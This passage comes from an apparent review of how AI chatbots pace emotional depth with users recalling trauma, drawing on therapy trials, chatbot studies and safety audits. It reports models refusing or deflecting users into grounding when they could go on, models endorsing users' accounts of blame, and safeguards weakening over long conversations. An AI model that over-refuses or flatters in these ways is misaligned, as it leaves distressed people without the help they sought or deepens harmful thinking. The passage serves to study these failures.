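The detector flags 250 people, but only 70 of them (28%) are overwhelmed. The other 180 are false alarms. They outnumber the correct flags because only one person in ten is overwhelmed, so even a modest error rate among the rest produces many mistakes. The detector also misses 30 people who needed steadying.

This detector's kappa would be 0.30 by the formula used for PAIR, about twice the 0.15 that PAIR achieved when separating high arousal from low. The comparison is rough because kappa depends on how common each state is, but the example probably overstates how well current models perform.

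The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many users are overwhelmed. If 300 of the 1,000 users were overwhelmed, as might happen on a service for people in crisis, the same detector would flag 350 people, 210 of them correctly (60%). If only 20 were overwhelmed, it would flag 210 people, 14 of them correctly (7%). A developer who tested the detector in a trauma clinic and then put it in a general chatbot could therefore find that far more of its flags were false alarms than the test suggested.

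A stricter detector would miss more overwhelmed people. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, it would flag 95 people, 50 of them correctly, and miss another 50 who were overwhelmed.

These figures assume one check per person, whereas a pacing system would check after every message. If each check had an independent 20% chance of a false alarm, a user who was fine throughout a conversation of ten messages would have an 89% chance of at least one:

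1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

In practice, the errors would cluster by user, because someone who writes dramatically would trigger the alarm repeatedly and a plain writer hardly ever would. Smoothing the estimates would reduce the false alarms but slow the response to real panic.

A detector this inaccurate could justify asking flagged users whether they want to continue, but not refusing to discuss the memory. If the model asks "Is this all right to keep talking about?", 180 people get a question they didn't need but can answer in a word. If the model refuses, it turns away 180 people who could have continued, and the 30 people the detector missed still get no protection.

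## Which clinical practices carry over to written exchange?

Therapists pace their work partly by reading the client's arousal. They also decide beforehand whether the client should do the work, how long each session will last, how it will end, and who will check on the client afterwards. A general chatbot has none of these arrangements by default, though a developer could build substitutes for several.

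### What a text system has to replace

A therapist can watch the client's face and breathing and listen to their voice as they speak, and can keep observing them when they fall silent. This makes titration very fast, since the therapist can stop halfway through a question if the client holds their breath. A model receives nothing until the user presses send, so it detects a bad reaction late, or never if the user stops typing. It can prompt the user for ratings, as PAIR did, but then the user has to notice the problem and report it. Therapists also steady clients with their voices, and short, plain messages are only a rough equivalent.

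A set session length limits how much a person faces at once. Someone who agrees to talk about a memory for 40 minutes knows the conversation will end, and the therapist can avoid opening a new subject near the end. Software can easily copy this limit. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, the chatbot began by asking whether the participant was safe, and the chat ended after an hour. Unlike those women, who had appointments, the man on the step can open a new chat whenever he likes.

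A chatbot can also ask a therapist's assessment questions in writing, such as which memory troubles the user most and who else is at home. Responding to a worrying answer is harder, because it may mean phoning the user or arranging care.

Therapists also plan the last few minutes of a session. They bring the client's attention back to the room and may ask about plans for the evening. A model can do the same, but it should decide how to stop before the difficult part begins, because a user may leave without warning.

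An app can send a message the next day in place of a therapist's follow-up, but this doesn't help much unless somebody is responsible for reading the reply.

### Written exposure therapy

The best evidence that people can do deep emotional work in writing comes from written exposure therapy, a PTSD treatment that the psychologists Denise Sloan and Brian Marx developed. It usually takes five sessions. In the first, which lasts an hour, the therapist explains PTSD and the reasons for the treatment, then gives specific instructions for writing about the trauma. The patient writes for 30 minutes, and the therapist then briefly asks whether anything made the writing difficult. The other sessions repeat the writing and last 40 to 45 minutes. Patients get no homework and no prior training in coping skills.

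Sloan's team has compared written exposure therapy with two longer treatments. *A Brief Exposure-Based Treatment vs Cognitive Processing Therapy for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2018) and Sloan, Marx and colleagues' *Effect of Written Exposure Therapy vs Cognitive Processing Therapy* (2022) compared it with cognitive processing therapy, a 12-session treatment that teaches patients to question their beliefs about the trauma. A third trial compared it with prolonged exposure, and patients improved significantly with both treatments, according to VA's *Study finds written exposure therapy effective option for treating PTSD* (2023).

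| Trial | Patients | Longer treatment | Dropout from written exposure | Dropout from longer treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 126 veterans and civilians | Cognitive processing therapy | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| 2022 | 169 serving military personnel | Cognitive processing therapy | 23.5% | 45.2% |
| 2023 | 178 veterans | Prolonged exposure | 12.5% | 35.6% |

Written exposure may have lower dropout simply because a course of five sessions gives people fewer chances to leave. In the 2022 trial, about 24% of both groups left within the first five sessions. The written exposure group also had more adverse events that the researchers attributed to the study, most often anxiety. So people may find writing no easier to bear than talking.

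All three were non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an established one by more than a margin set in advance. Written exposure met this standard in each trial, but the 2018 and 2022 trials used a generous margin of ten points on an 80-point interview. After ten weeks, the military personnel had improved by 5.2 points with written exposure and 9.1 with the longer treatment, and the true difference could have been as large as 6.8 points. By week 30 the gap had shrunk to 0.3 points, although many people missed that assessment. Written exposure may therefore work more slowly, at least in this group, which improved only modestly with either treatment. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the largest difference between written exposure and prolonged exposure was 2.4 points, in favour of writing.

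These patients had screening and support that a chatbot user lacks. Assessors had diagnosed their PTSD, and the 2018 and 2022 trials excluded people with psychosis and people at high or immediate risk of suicide. A therapist gave the instructions and spoke to each patient after the writing. Researchers have since taken the method outside specialist clinics. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a trial of 700 primary care patients with PTSD in which one treatment sequence began with an antidepressant and then added written exposure.

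Written exposure challenges the case for pacing because nobody adjusts the task while the patient writes. Many patients evidently got through half an hour of writing about their worst memory without such adjustments. But the format does set limits, since the patient knows when the writing will stop and that a therapist will then ask about it. A fixed time may achieve some of what advocates of pacing expect from tracking arousal.

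The patient also writes without interruption, so the method doesn't support having a chatbot keep asking questions or offering interpretations. The nearest equivalent for the man on the step would be to let him write about the whole evening before the model replies at any length.

#### Writing without a therapist

In expressive writing, a technique from the psychologist James Pennebaker, people write about an upsetting experience for perhaps 15 or 20 minutes on several days. They usually have no diagnosis, and no therapist responds. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 146 randomised studies, Joanne Frattaroli found a small average benefit, with a correlation of about 0.08 between this kind of writing and better outcomes, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations.

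Improvements are larger in written exposure trials, but those patients were ill and had more room to improve, so the difference doesn't measure what the therapist adds. Frattaroli's result suggests that putting a painful experience into words is usually safe and slightly helpful for people in general, but it is weak evidence that one night of typing will bring much relief.

### Internet treatment with a therapist

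Therapists have treated PTSD over the internet for about two decades. The early programme Interapy is especially close to a text chat, since patients complete writing assignments and therapists answer in writing. Knaevelsrud and Maercker (2007), in *Internet-based treatment for PTSD reduces distress*, randomly assigned 96 people with post-traumatic stress reactions to ten sessions over five weeks or to a waiting list. Symptoms fell by 1.40 standard deviations more in the treated group. Patients also formed strong working relationships with their therapists without seeing or hearing them, though the therapists were still trained people.

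More recently, researchers have asked whether online treatment should address the trauma or only teach people to cope. In *Therapist-assisted online psychological therapies differing in trauma focus for post-traumatic stress disorder*, Ehlers, Wild and colleagues (2023) compared these options in 217 British adults. One treatment worked on the trauma memories, what they meant to the patient, and what triggered them. The other taught relaxation, mindfulness, problem solving and similar skills. A small third group waited three months before treatment.

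Patients rated their symptoms from 0 to 80. Both treated groups started at about 46 and had fallen to 27 after six weeks. At 13 weeks, the average was 15.4 with the trauma-focused treatment and 22.7 with the coping skills. The statistically adjusted difference was 4.9 points in the main analysis, just under the five that clinicians commonly consider meaningful, and 5.8 when the researchers included people who had started treatment after the waiting list. Coping skills evidently helped a great deal, though working on the memory helped somewhat more.

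Fewer than 10% of patients dropped out of either the trauma-focused treatment or the coping-skills treatment. After 13 weeks, symptoms had worsened in three of the 31 people on the waiting list and in nobody who had the trauma-focused treatment. The advantage of trauma-focused treatment over coping skills was also greater for people with high dissociation or symptoms of complex PTSD, whom a cautious developer might well have steered towards breathing exercises.

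The therapists in this trial were clinical psychologists. They phoned each patient every week for about 20 minutes, sent messages in between, and could read what the patient had written in the programme. A clinician interviewed everyone before treatment and excluded people with a history of psychosis, current substance dependence, borderline personality disorder or acute suicide risk. The patients said they greatly valued the calls and messages. Ehlers and colleagues estimate that online treatment needed less than half the usual therapist time, which is still several hours per patient.

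#### The RAPID trial

RAPID, another British trial, compared online treatment with the same kind of therapy in person. Bisson, Ariti and colleagues (2022) assigned 196 adults to either an eight-step programme called Spring or up to 12 face-to-face sessions (*Guided, internet based, cognitive behavioural therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*). Spring teaches grounding in its second step and anxiety management in its third. In the fifth, the therapist helps the patient begin a written account of the trauma, which the patient finishes alone and then reads every day.

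After 16 weeks, the online group's symptoms were only one point worse on an 80-point interview, and the range of uncertainty stayed within the trial's five-point margin. After a year the gap was 3.2 points and could have been as large as six, so face-to-face therapy may have lasting advantages. Ten people withdrew from the online treatment and four from in-person therapy. Because Spring always teaches grounding before the trauma account, the trial can't show whether patients needed it.

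The treatment was also only partly online. The therapist first met the patient for an hour, then for four half-hour meetings, usually face to face, with calls or emails in between. RAPID took only people with mild or moderate PTSD from a single event, which would leave out many survivors of childhood abuse.

Screening also takes a lot of work. RAPID's records show that staff had to follow the procedure for assessing suicide or self-harm risk 105 times, 98 of them during telephone screening or the first assessment. They judged that none of these people was actively suicidal. A chatbot given the same statements would have to guess which were urgent, or send everyone to a crisis line.

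### Trials of generative AI

The best-known trial of a generative chatbot for mental health tested Therabot, which Dartmouth researchers trained on examples of therapy prepared by experts. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Some could use Therabot immediately, and the rest joined a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders.

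These results are encouraging for a text-only system, particularly since Therabot ran on Falcon and Llama 2, open models that are now far out of date. But the trial did not recruit people for PTSD, and it compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is a weak control.

The trial tested Therabot with a research team supervising it, so the safety record also depended on people. In an interview with Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, Therabot's lead developer, Nick Jacobson, says staff monitored every message to and from the chatbot in near real time. If software detected a serious risk, a red button began to flash in the app, and the team received an alert and contacted the participant.

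Jacobson also explains that Therabot matches its technique to the user's problem. Someone who avoids people because of social anxiety, for example, would get exposure, starting with easy situations and building up. These small steps follow a plan for the problem, but Jacobson describes no rule for making replies less emotionally deep when the user becomes agitated.

Other trials are further from trauma work. *VChatter* (2025) tested simulated exposure for social anxiety with ten people over six days. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compared a generative version of the self-help chatbot Woebot with a scripted one in 160 adults over two weeks, with no follow-up. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused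 therapy, to ChatGPT or to assessment alone.

In the 2026 pilot *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues had 125 adults use their company's chatbot for two weeks. Depression and anxiety each fell by about a third of a standard deviation, but there was no comparison group. The chatbot's instructions emphasized emotional safety and ruled out a directive style. Users found it validating but complained that its conversations lacked depth, and a fixed limit on depth would probably draw the same complaint.

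Of the 3,406 people who completed the pilot's screening questions, only 184 were eligible. The researchers excluded anyone with recent thoughts of suicide or self-harm, serious mental illness or a current therapist. Even in this low-risk group, ten people triggered a safety alert within two weeks, and clinicians reviewed each transcript within two hours. Three of those alerts concerned possible danger from someone else, which careful pacing would not have fixed.

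None of these trials varied the depth of the chatbot's replies according to the user's state. As of late 2026, no published trial appears to have tested a language model delivering trauma-focused treatment to patients. The nearest research uses simulated patients. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) gave four models 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure and found that the models tended to ground or reassure the patient when the treatment called for staying with the memory.

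### What practitioners worry about

In *Navigating Emotions Through Art* (Wu, Kumar and Picard, 2025), 17 art therapists gave feedback on an MIT chatbot intended for young people with developmental trauma. They saw potential in it, but one risk they raised was that a conversation might bring up negative emotions that the chatbot then failed to help the young person process. The paper reports therapists' opinions from the first phase of the project, not young people's reactions. Still, the worry applies to any model that asks a good question but can't respond usefully when the answer is painful.

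*Potential uses of AI in EMDR practice*, a 2026 EMDR Association UK article by a British trauma therapist, proposes that therapist and client together design a compassionate AI figure for the client to talk to between sessions. The client would use it to feel less alone, and also to revisit early memories at home and imagine a different outcome in which the figure protects them. The therapist would later reinforce the changes with EMDR. The article presents this as a concept and reports no trial of it.

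Rewriting a childhood scene is deep work, so the proposal goes beyond the containment that people usually have in mind for support between sessions. The therapist recognizes that clients may slip into a childlike state and temporarily lose some of their dual awareness, the sense of being safe in the present while remembering the past. The article therefore recommends introducing the work gradually, keeping it close to therapy, and bringing emotionally charged chats to the next session. It also warns that models tend to agree with clients and that lonely clients may come to rely on them. Yet it says the exercise works best in private, where nobody can see a client losing dual awareness, and the therapist's precautions may not make up for that.

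The article advises against this use for people in crisis, people with severe dissociation or psychosis, and people with very little access to human support afterwards. The last exclusion would cover many people who now bring painful memories to a general chatbot, possibly including the man on the step.

### Sorting the practices

Practices that rely on words and agreements carry over to text much better than those that rely on observing someone or acting on their behalf.

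| Practice | Carries over | In a written exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Asking permission | Well | The user can reread the offer and take time to answer |
| Small steps | Well | The model asks one question about one part of the memory |
| Orienting to the present | Well | The model asks what the user can see and hear in the room |
| Planned stopping | Well | The user and the model agree on a time or a stop word first |
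| Teaching coping skills | Partly | The user can learn an exercise, but nobody sees how it goes |
| Checking the reaction | Partly | The model depends on what the user notices and reports |
| Screening | Partly | The questions work in writing, but somebody must act on the answers |
| Following up | Partly | An app can send a message but can't make sure the user is safe |
| Noticing shutdown the user doesn't report | Poorly | It needs someone who can see or hear the user |
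| Responding to danger | Poorly | It needs someone who can reach the user and take responsibility |

Here, a practice carries over "well" if a model can carry it out, even if trials haven't shown that it helps in a chat. Small steps have some clinical support. *Graduated exposure to traumatic events decreases distress during prolonged exposure therapy* (Buccellato, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that a gradual approach made prolonged exposure less distressing. Less distress during therapy doesn't necessarily mean a better recovery, but it matters to someone who is alone late at night.

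Orienting to the present works in text only if the timing is right. A patient can learn grounding from a screen, as Spring's users did. But if the model suggests grounding whenever the man seems upset, it will make the mistake that Suhas and colleagues observed. Grounding fits better at an agreed stopping point, or when he writes as though he were back on the step.

Planned stopping may be the most useful practice to borrow because the model doesn't have to estimate the user's arousal. The model could suggest spending 20 minutes on the evening the user wants to discuss, then talking about something else before he goes to bed. This would give him a natural place to stop, though he may ignore the limit, and the model can't hold him to it as a therapist can when the next appointment is due.

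Coping skills are also fairly easy to teach online. *Efficacy of a hybrid psychoeducational and skills-based therapy (Trauma PORTAL) for adults* describes a trial of online modules with virtual groups for survivors of childhood trauma. Participants' emotion regulation improved, and their self-rated PTSD symptoms fell by 0.44 standard deviations more than with usual treatment, although clinicians' ratings showed no significant difference. Therapists led the groups, so the trial provides little evidence about people who practise alone.

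For the practices that carry over poorly, a developer could bring in a person, as the Therabot team did. This is possible for 210 participants but would be very expensive for hundreds of millions of users. A cheaper option would be to ask users to name someone the model can suggest contacting, such as a therapist, a sister or a friend who stays up late, though users would still have to make the call themselves.

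## How current models time questions, comfort and interpretation

Even without a pacing system, a model chooses how emotionally deep to go in every reply. Recent studies suggest that models' choices differ from those of clinicians and depend heavily on the models' instructions and the earlier conversation.

### Questions and interpretations

Baldo and colleagues used their scheme of ten therapeutic moves to compare models with clinicians. The moves include inquiry, interpretation and "process alignment", which means checking with the client that the pace, depth or direction feels right. In one test, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra) read real sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) or related treatments up to a certain point and wrote the therapist's next turn. In another, the models led whole sessions with a client played by another model. A separate model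 labelled the moves, and it agreed with psychologists about as well as the psychologists agreed with one another.

| Share of turns that include the move | Clinicians | Models continuing real sessions | Models leading simulated sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Reflection or validation | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
| Interpretation | 3.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Teaching or practising a skill | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
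| Process alignment | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

When the models continued real sessions, they asked questions more than twice as often as the clinicians and reflected about a third as often. In one session, a client whose marriage had just ended reported feeling very low and anxious. The therapist suggested starting with the depression and asked if that was all right. Of 16 replies from the models, 14 only asked for more information, such as how long ago the divorce happened.

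The instructions probably explain part of this difference. They limited the models to two sentences and one thing per turn, so a model could not reflect back what someone said and then ask a question, as a therapist often does. They also told the models to "go deep" when a topic came up. The 64.4% figure may therefore overstate how often these models question people in ordinary chats.

The results for interpretation matter more for pacing. The models interpreted about half as often as clinicians when they followed a real therapist, but about four times as often when they led the session. The second comparison is loose because the clients were different. Still, the models may have interpreted less in real sessions because they had the therapist's earlier turns to imitate. A chatbot has no such turns to imitate when a man tells it about the step at half past one in the morning, so it may be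 more likely to offer him a theory about his father.

The models also continued skills exercises that a therapist had begun, but they almost never started one themselves. If the man began to panic, a model like these might not suggest grounding unless its instructions mentioned it.

The table also suggests that models rarely check whether the pace suits the client, but the evidence is weak. Only nine turns in the psychologists' annotations counted as process alignment, and their agreement on that label was 0.33, where 1 is perfect. The category also covers only what therapists say about the process. A therapist who slows down by asking an easier question is pacing the session, but that turn would count as inquiry.

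#### Offering the moves as tools

Baldo and colleagues then gave the models the ten moves as software tools and required them to call at least one before each reply. This roughly halved the average difference between the models' rates and the clinicians', from 7.83 to 4.18 percentage points. Describing the moves in the instructions instead reduced it only to 7.28. With the tools, the difference fell most for GPT-5.6 Terra, from 9.26 to 2.18, and least for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 9.49 to 7.53.

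The tools changed which moves the models used more than they changed anything resembling pacing. When the models continued real sessions, inquiry fell from 64.4% to 44.1% of turns. But in the simulated sessions, interpretation stayed at 14.3%, and process alignment rose only from 0.6% to 1.3%. The share of cases where at least one of four attempted replies used the same move as the therapist rose from 55% to 63%, so the models still often chose a different move.

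These figures measure how closely the models resemble clinicians, and nobody measured whether clients benefited. The therapists in the transcripts may themselves have asked too few questions or interpreted too little.

### Comfort, containment and endorsement

Without a length limit, models seem to do several things in one reply. Chi and colleagues rated 8,930 GPT-5.6 replies to venting and advice-seeking posts. Each of the three soothing behaviours appeared in at least 80% of the replies, and each of the three reframing behaviours in at least 68%. Many people therefore got both comfort and a new way of seeing their problem in the same message, based on a single post.

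Two other models scored containment. They first judged whether a reply did anything specific to lower the person's arousal, and gave it a 0 if it didn't. Otherwise they rated it on the four-point scale, where 1 meant no real effort to steady the person and 4 meant the reply combined several ways of steadying them or led them through one.

The scale measures how much containment a reply offers, but not whether the person needs it. Chi and colleagues told the judges to ignore how well the reply suited the situation, so a breathing exercise would score 4 even if the man on the step was calm and had asked to talk about his father. The judges also rated how aroused each writer seemed, but the researchers left those ratings out of their main scores. Comparing the arousal ratings with the containment scores would be an easy way to test whether the model gives more containment to people who seem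 more agitated.

Replies to people who were venting scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on soothing than replies to people asking for advice, and people's language was somewhat more aroused when they vented. The model may have been responding to their arousal, or to the lack of a request for advice. Replies to venting also scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on endorsement, or 0.23 after adjustment for the post's length, topic, negative emotion and interpersonal conflict. So a model that comforts upset people more may also agree more readily with their account of who is to blame.

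A two-sentence instruction changed this balance. The model soothed more when told it was either a close friend or a licensed therapist. It also reframed more and endorsed less as a therapist, but did the opposite as a friend. A user who asks a chatbot to talk like a friend may therefore be challenged less without intending to be.

#### Do models vary their support enough?

Models also seem to rely on a narrower set of strategies than people do. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark led by the company Hippocratic AI, compares how 12 people and 16 models replied to the same 300 emotional conversations. The researchers sorted the replies into 15 support strategies. The gap between the most and least common strategies was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 points for the model families. Models leaned on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people more often changed their approach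 to suit the conversation.

In 20 of the conversations, the person seeking support was angry, sceptical or unwilling to accept help. Human helpers were more likely to name the tension or set a boundary, whereas models tended to repeat reassurance and problem-solving. Continuing to reassure someone who has rejected reassurance is poor pacing, although 20 conversations are too few to say how common it is. Newer models have since replaced those the benchmark tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Varying strategies also doesn't guarantee good timing, because a helper could switch between them at random.

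### Moving to solutions too soon

Clinicians criticize models more for rushing to solutions than for interpreting too deeply. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied moments when the relationship between helper and client becomes strained, such as when the client withdraws or complains. They wrote 21 short conversations between a client and a chatbot, and had ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 each write the next reply. Twenty-two clinicians and trainees rated the replies 2.99 out of 5 for effectiveness on average.

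The clinicians' most common complaint was that the models moved on to solutions before the client could explore what was wrong. The models also assumed feelings instead of asking about them. One clinician objected that the replies assumed the client was "in a lot of pain". In another conversation, the client wanted to explain the background, but the chatbot kept pressing a plan to do something twice a week.

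Some clinicians also found the replies too shallow, because they validated a feeling without encouraging the client to say more about it. A reply can be both too fast and too shallow. For example, immediately advising the man on the step to write his father a letter would hurry him past the memory without helping him understand it.

The models chose exactly the intended type of strain in at least 90% of the conversations, compared with 56% for the clinicians. The test favoured the models because Lee and colleagues had written the conversations from the manual that defines the types, so the text contained clear cues. Even when the models labelled the strain correctly, clinicians did not think their replies were highly effective. This is a problem for any pacing system that assumes a model will respond well once it has identified the user's state.

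The task may have made the models seem hastier than they are. The models had to pick one repair strategy and write one reply, while the clinicians could describe a process with several steps. Several clinicians considered the replies a reasonable first move, and some saw nothing in them that would worsen the strain. The clinicians also disagreed about what good timing looked like. Some praised the models' validation, and others thought it came too late or missed what the client felt.

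#### Premature advice after a crisis

Advice can also come too early over days or weeks. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, simulated long relationships between users and an assistant with a memory. Halfway through 60 sessions, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. The researchers worked with mental health professionals to define when each kind of advice would be well timed:

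| The user's state | Immediate steadying | Links to further support | Long-term care |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis now | Well timed | Premature, unless needed for safety or invited | Premature, unless invited |
| Calmer but still hurting | Well timed | Premature, unless invited | Premature, unless invited |
| Ready for next steps | Lagging | Well timed | Premature, unless invited |
| Rebuilding a routine | Lagging | Well timed | Well timed |

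A user moved to the next state only after two separate messages showed signs of it, and a new crisis returned them to the first state. If a user who had just stopped panicking wrote "that exercise helped", suggesting a long-term plan would count as premature unless they had asked for one.

When users never mentioned the crisis again, 20.8% of the assistant's advice was premature. When they came back to it, the figure fell to 14.9%, which suggests that the assistant timed its advice better when users told it more. The rate also depended on how they were recovering:

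| How the user was doing on returning to the crisis | Premature advice |
|---|---|
| Stalled: very distressed, then disengaged | 18.4% |
| Recovering steadily | 10.1% |
| Torn between progress and hopelessness | 7.7% |
| Claimed to be fine but showed signs of distress | 3.4% |

The assistant was most likely to move too fast with users who were stuck, which is worrying because they seemed least able to use a long-term plan. It could also move too slowly with users who had gone through an anxiety crisis. When these users were ready for more and did not bring the crisis up again, 42% of its advice was still about immediate steadying.

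The assistant adjusted slightly to users' tone. With users who sounded upset, it gave advice in 65% of its turns, compared with 69% to 73% for other tones, and it asked more questions and offered more affirmation. This looks like a mild form of pacing, although nobody had designed the assistant to do it.

The definition of premature advice is based on the assumption that steadying the user should come before long-term care, as in phase-based treatment. But trials have found that many trauma patients do well without a preparatory phase. The exception for users who ask for more makes the definition less rigid. The 20.8% figure also covers only advice, so it does not show how often a model interprets too early.

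### What simulated users and single replies leave out

A simulated user cannot be harmed, so researchers can test models in situations that would be dangerous for real people. But the simulation may omit the behaviour that makes pacing difficult. In Baldo and colleagues' simulated sessions, the client had to send at least 40 messages and raise a new subject if the conversation slowed. A real client who felt overwhelmed could go quiet or leave.

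Min and colleagues drew on the chat histories of 22 people to make their simulated users more realistic, but they scripted the crises and recoveries. A small language model played the users, one mid-sized open model played the assistant, and other models judged the timing. The results show how this assistant responds to certain messages, but not how often real people send such messages or whether badly timed advice leaves them worse off.

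Generated therapy sessions also seem to vary less emotionally than real ones. *Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 58 real CBT sessions, drawn from 76 collected from public videos, with generated sessions about similar problems. The researchers used a list of words rated for arousal to track the average over each conversation. Arousal varied far more in the real conversations (an effect size of 0.84, where 1 is the maximum). The difference was less consistent for clients alone and was significant in six of ten comparisons.

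Wang and colleagues also found that the rise and fall of emotion in real sessions hardly matched that in generated ones. This is limited evidence, because real sessions hardly matched one another either, word lists are a poor guide to arousal, and the generated sessions come from a 2024 dataset. But if simulated clients are too emotionally steady, a test will seldom present the model with a sudden surge of panic, and training on such sessions would give a model few examples of a therapist handling one.

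A different limitation is that Chi and colleagues, Lee and colleagues and *HEART* all judged one reply at a time. A single reply can show that a model offered the man a theory about his father, but not whether it would drop the theory if he answered "I feel sick". Titration depends on how the helper responds to the person's reaction, so a test of it needs at least two replies with a genuine reaction between them.

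### Why user preference may miss poor pacing

Developers often train models by asking raters which of two replies they prefer, and the model learns to write more replies like the ones they chose. If raters can't see a problem in a reply, this training won't correct it.

Chi and colleagues tested whether ordinary readers notice endorsement. They showed replies to 94 American adults and compared their judgements with those of two clinically trained raters. Both trained raters found endorsement in 30 cases, and a majority of the ordinary readers caught it in 18 of them (60%). The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement (0.40), so some of the cases may have been debatable.

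Readers also rated the replies about equally helpful whichever role the model played. On a scale from 0 to 4, the replies averaged 2.73 with no role, 2.87 as a friend and 2.78 as a therapist. Training on these ratings would do little to favor the therapist replies over the friend replies, although the friend replies endorsed more and reframed less.

A formula that developers commonly use shows why:

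chance that raters prefer reply A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here *a* and *b* are the scores that the training assigns to replies A and B. If raters choose each reply half the time, the scores are equal and the training favours neither. Suppose reply A asks the man what he remembers about the step, and reply B offers an eloquent theory about his father. If 60 of 100 raters choose the theory (an invented figure), its score will be about 0.41 higher, and the model will learn to offer theories more often. The raters may be right that the theory is better written, but their choices don't show how it affects the man when he lies awake thinking about it.

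*HEART* shows how replies can win such comparisons without being better adapted to the person. Human raters preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the human-written one in 35.8%, even though the human writers varied their strategies more. The researchers think the models' steady warmth and fluency explain much of their appeal. They stress that they measured how empathic a reply seems to a reader, which may differ from how supported the person feels after the conversation.

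Neither team trained a model on these preferences or asked raters about pacing, so the link is an inference. But poor pacing should be even harder to spot than endorsement. Endorsement is visible in the reply itself, whereas the same interpretation may be well timed for one person and badly timed for another. A calm rater can't tell how the reply would feel to someone who is panicking.

User ratings would help, since users know how a reply made them feel. However, most would rate it straight away, before they knew whether they could sleep, and people who left in distress might not rate it at all. Asking again the next day would capture more of the effect.

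Developers could also use a model to check for specific behaviour, such as an interpretation that comes straight after a user loses track of the conversation. Chi and colleagues' two judge models agreed fairly well with the trained raters on soothing, reframing and endorsement (0.63 to 0.72), so such automatic checks seem feasible. But clinicians would first have to agree on which interpretations come too early, and those in Lee and colleagues' study could not always agree on when to validate a feeling.

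## The harms of too little and too much containment

A model that misjudges how much someone can handle can do harm in either direction. Under-containment means going deeper, or intensifying emotion, when the person needs steadying. Over-containment means calming, deflecting or referring elsewhere someone who could have gone further and wanted to. Researchers know more about under-containment, which is easier to spot in a transcript than over-containment, since a user who feels dismissed may stop writing.

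### How harm builds over many turns

A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so a small mistake can influence everything that follows. Suppose the man on the step writes that his father never wanted him, and the model mirrors this with "You felt he never wanted you." When he adds that his brother was the favourite, the model endorses the claim by answering, "He chose your brother over you," and asks when else this happened. By three in the morning they have listed six more occasions, and neither has mentioned the father's apology. Each reply was warm, and someone who read only one might see little wrong with it.

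In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that most safety tests miss this kind of harm because they score a single reply or the end of a short conversation. They point out that people can deteriorate, for example by losing sleep or withdrawing from others, even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe.

OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. Morrin and colleagues describe the company's 40-turn test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave desirable replies less often as the conversation went on. The October version was more stable.

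#### The audit of 810 conversations

The most detailed evidence of this build-up comes from *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). One model played users with five kinds of vulnerability: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment. Each user also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The researchers ran every combination three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

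Another model rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10. The ratings rose as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Users without a vulnerability received less concerning replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ratings and Grok 4 the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok.

The design of the audit probably accounts for some of the rise. The simulated user had instructions to provoke a failure, and the conversation stopped when the simulated user judged that it had succeeded. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against treating the results as estimates of how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The audit also did not include a user with PTSD or a traumatic memory.

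Twenty-seven clinicians checked a sample of the ratings. Their scores correlated with the automated ones at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians who rated the same exchange. The automated judge was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but clinicians often disagreed about what was concerning.

The researchers call the pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which supportive replies strengthen the thinking that keeps a person unwell. According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer objected that rising risk doesn't prove there is a loop, since a chatbot might get worse whatever the user wrote. In a further test included in the published article, the researchers replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, and the exchanges that followed were safer. This supports correcting course early, although a simulated user may recover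 more readily than a person.

Another reviewer stressed that validating emotions is fundamental to good therapy for psychosis, and that problems begin when the helper validates the belief. Throughout the night, the model could tell the man that the memory sounds lonely without ever agreeing that his father didn't want him.

#### Longer conversations

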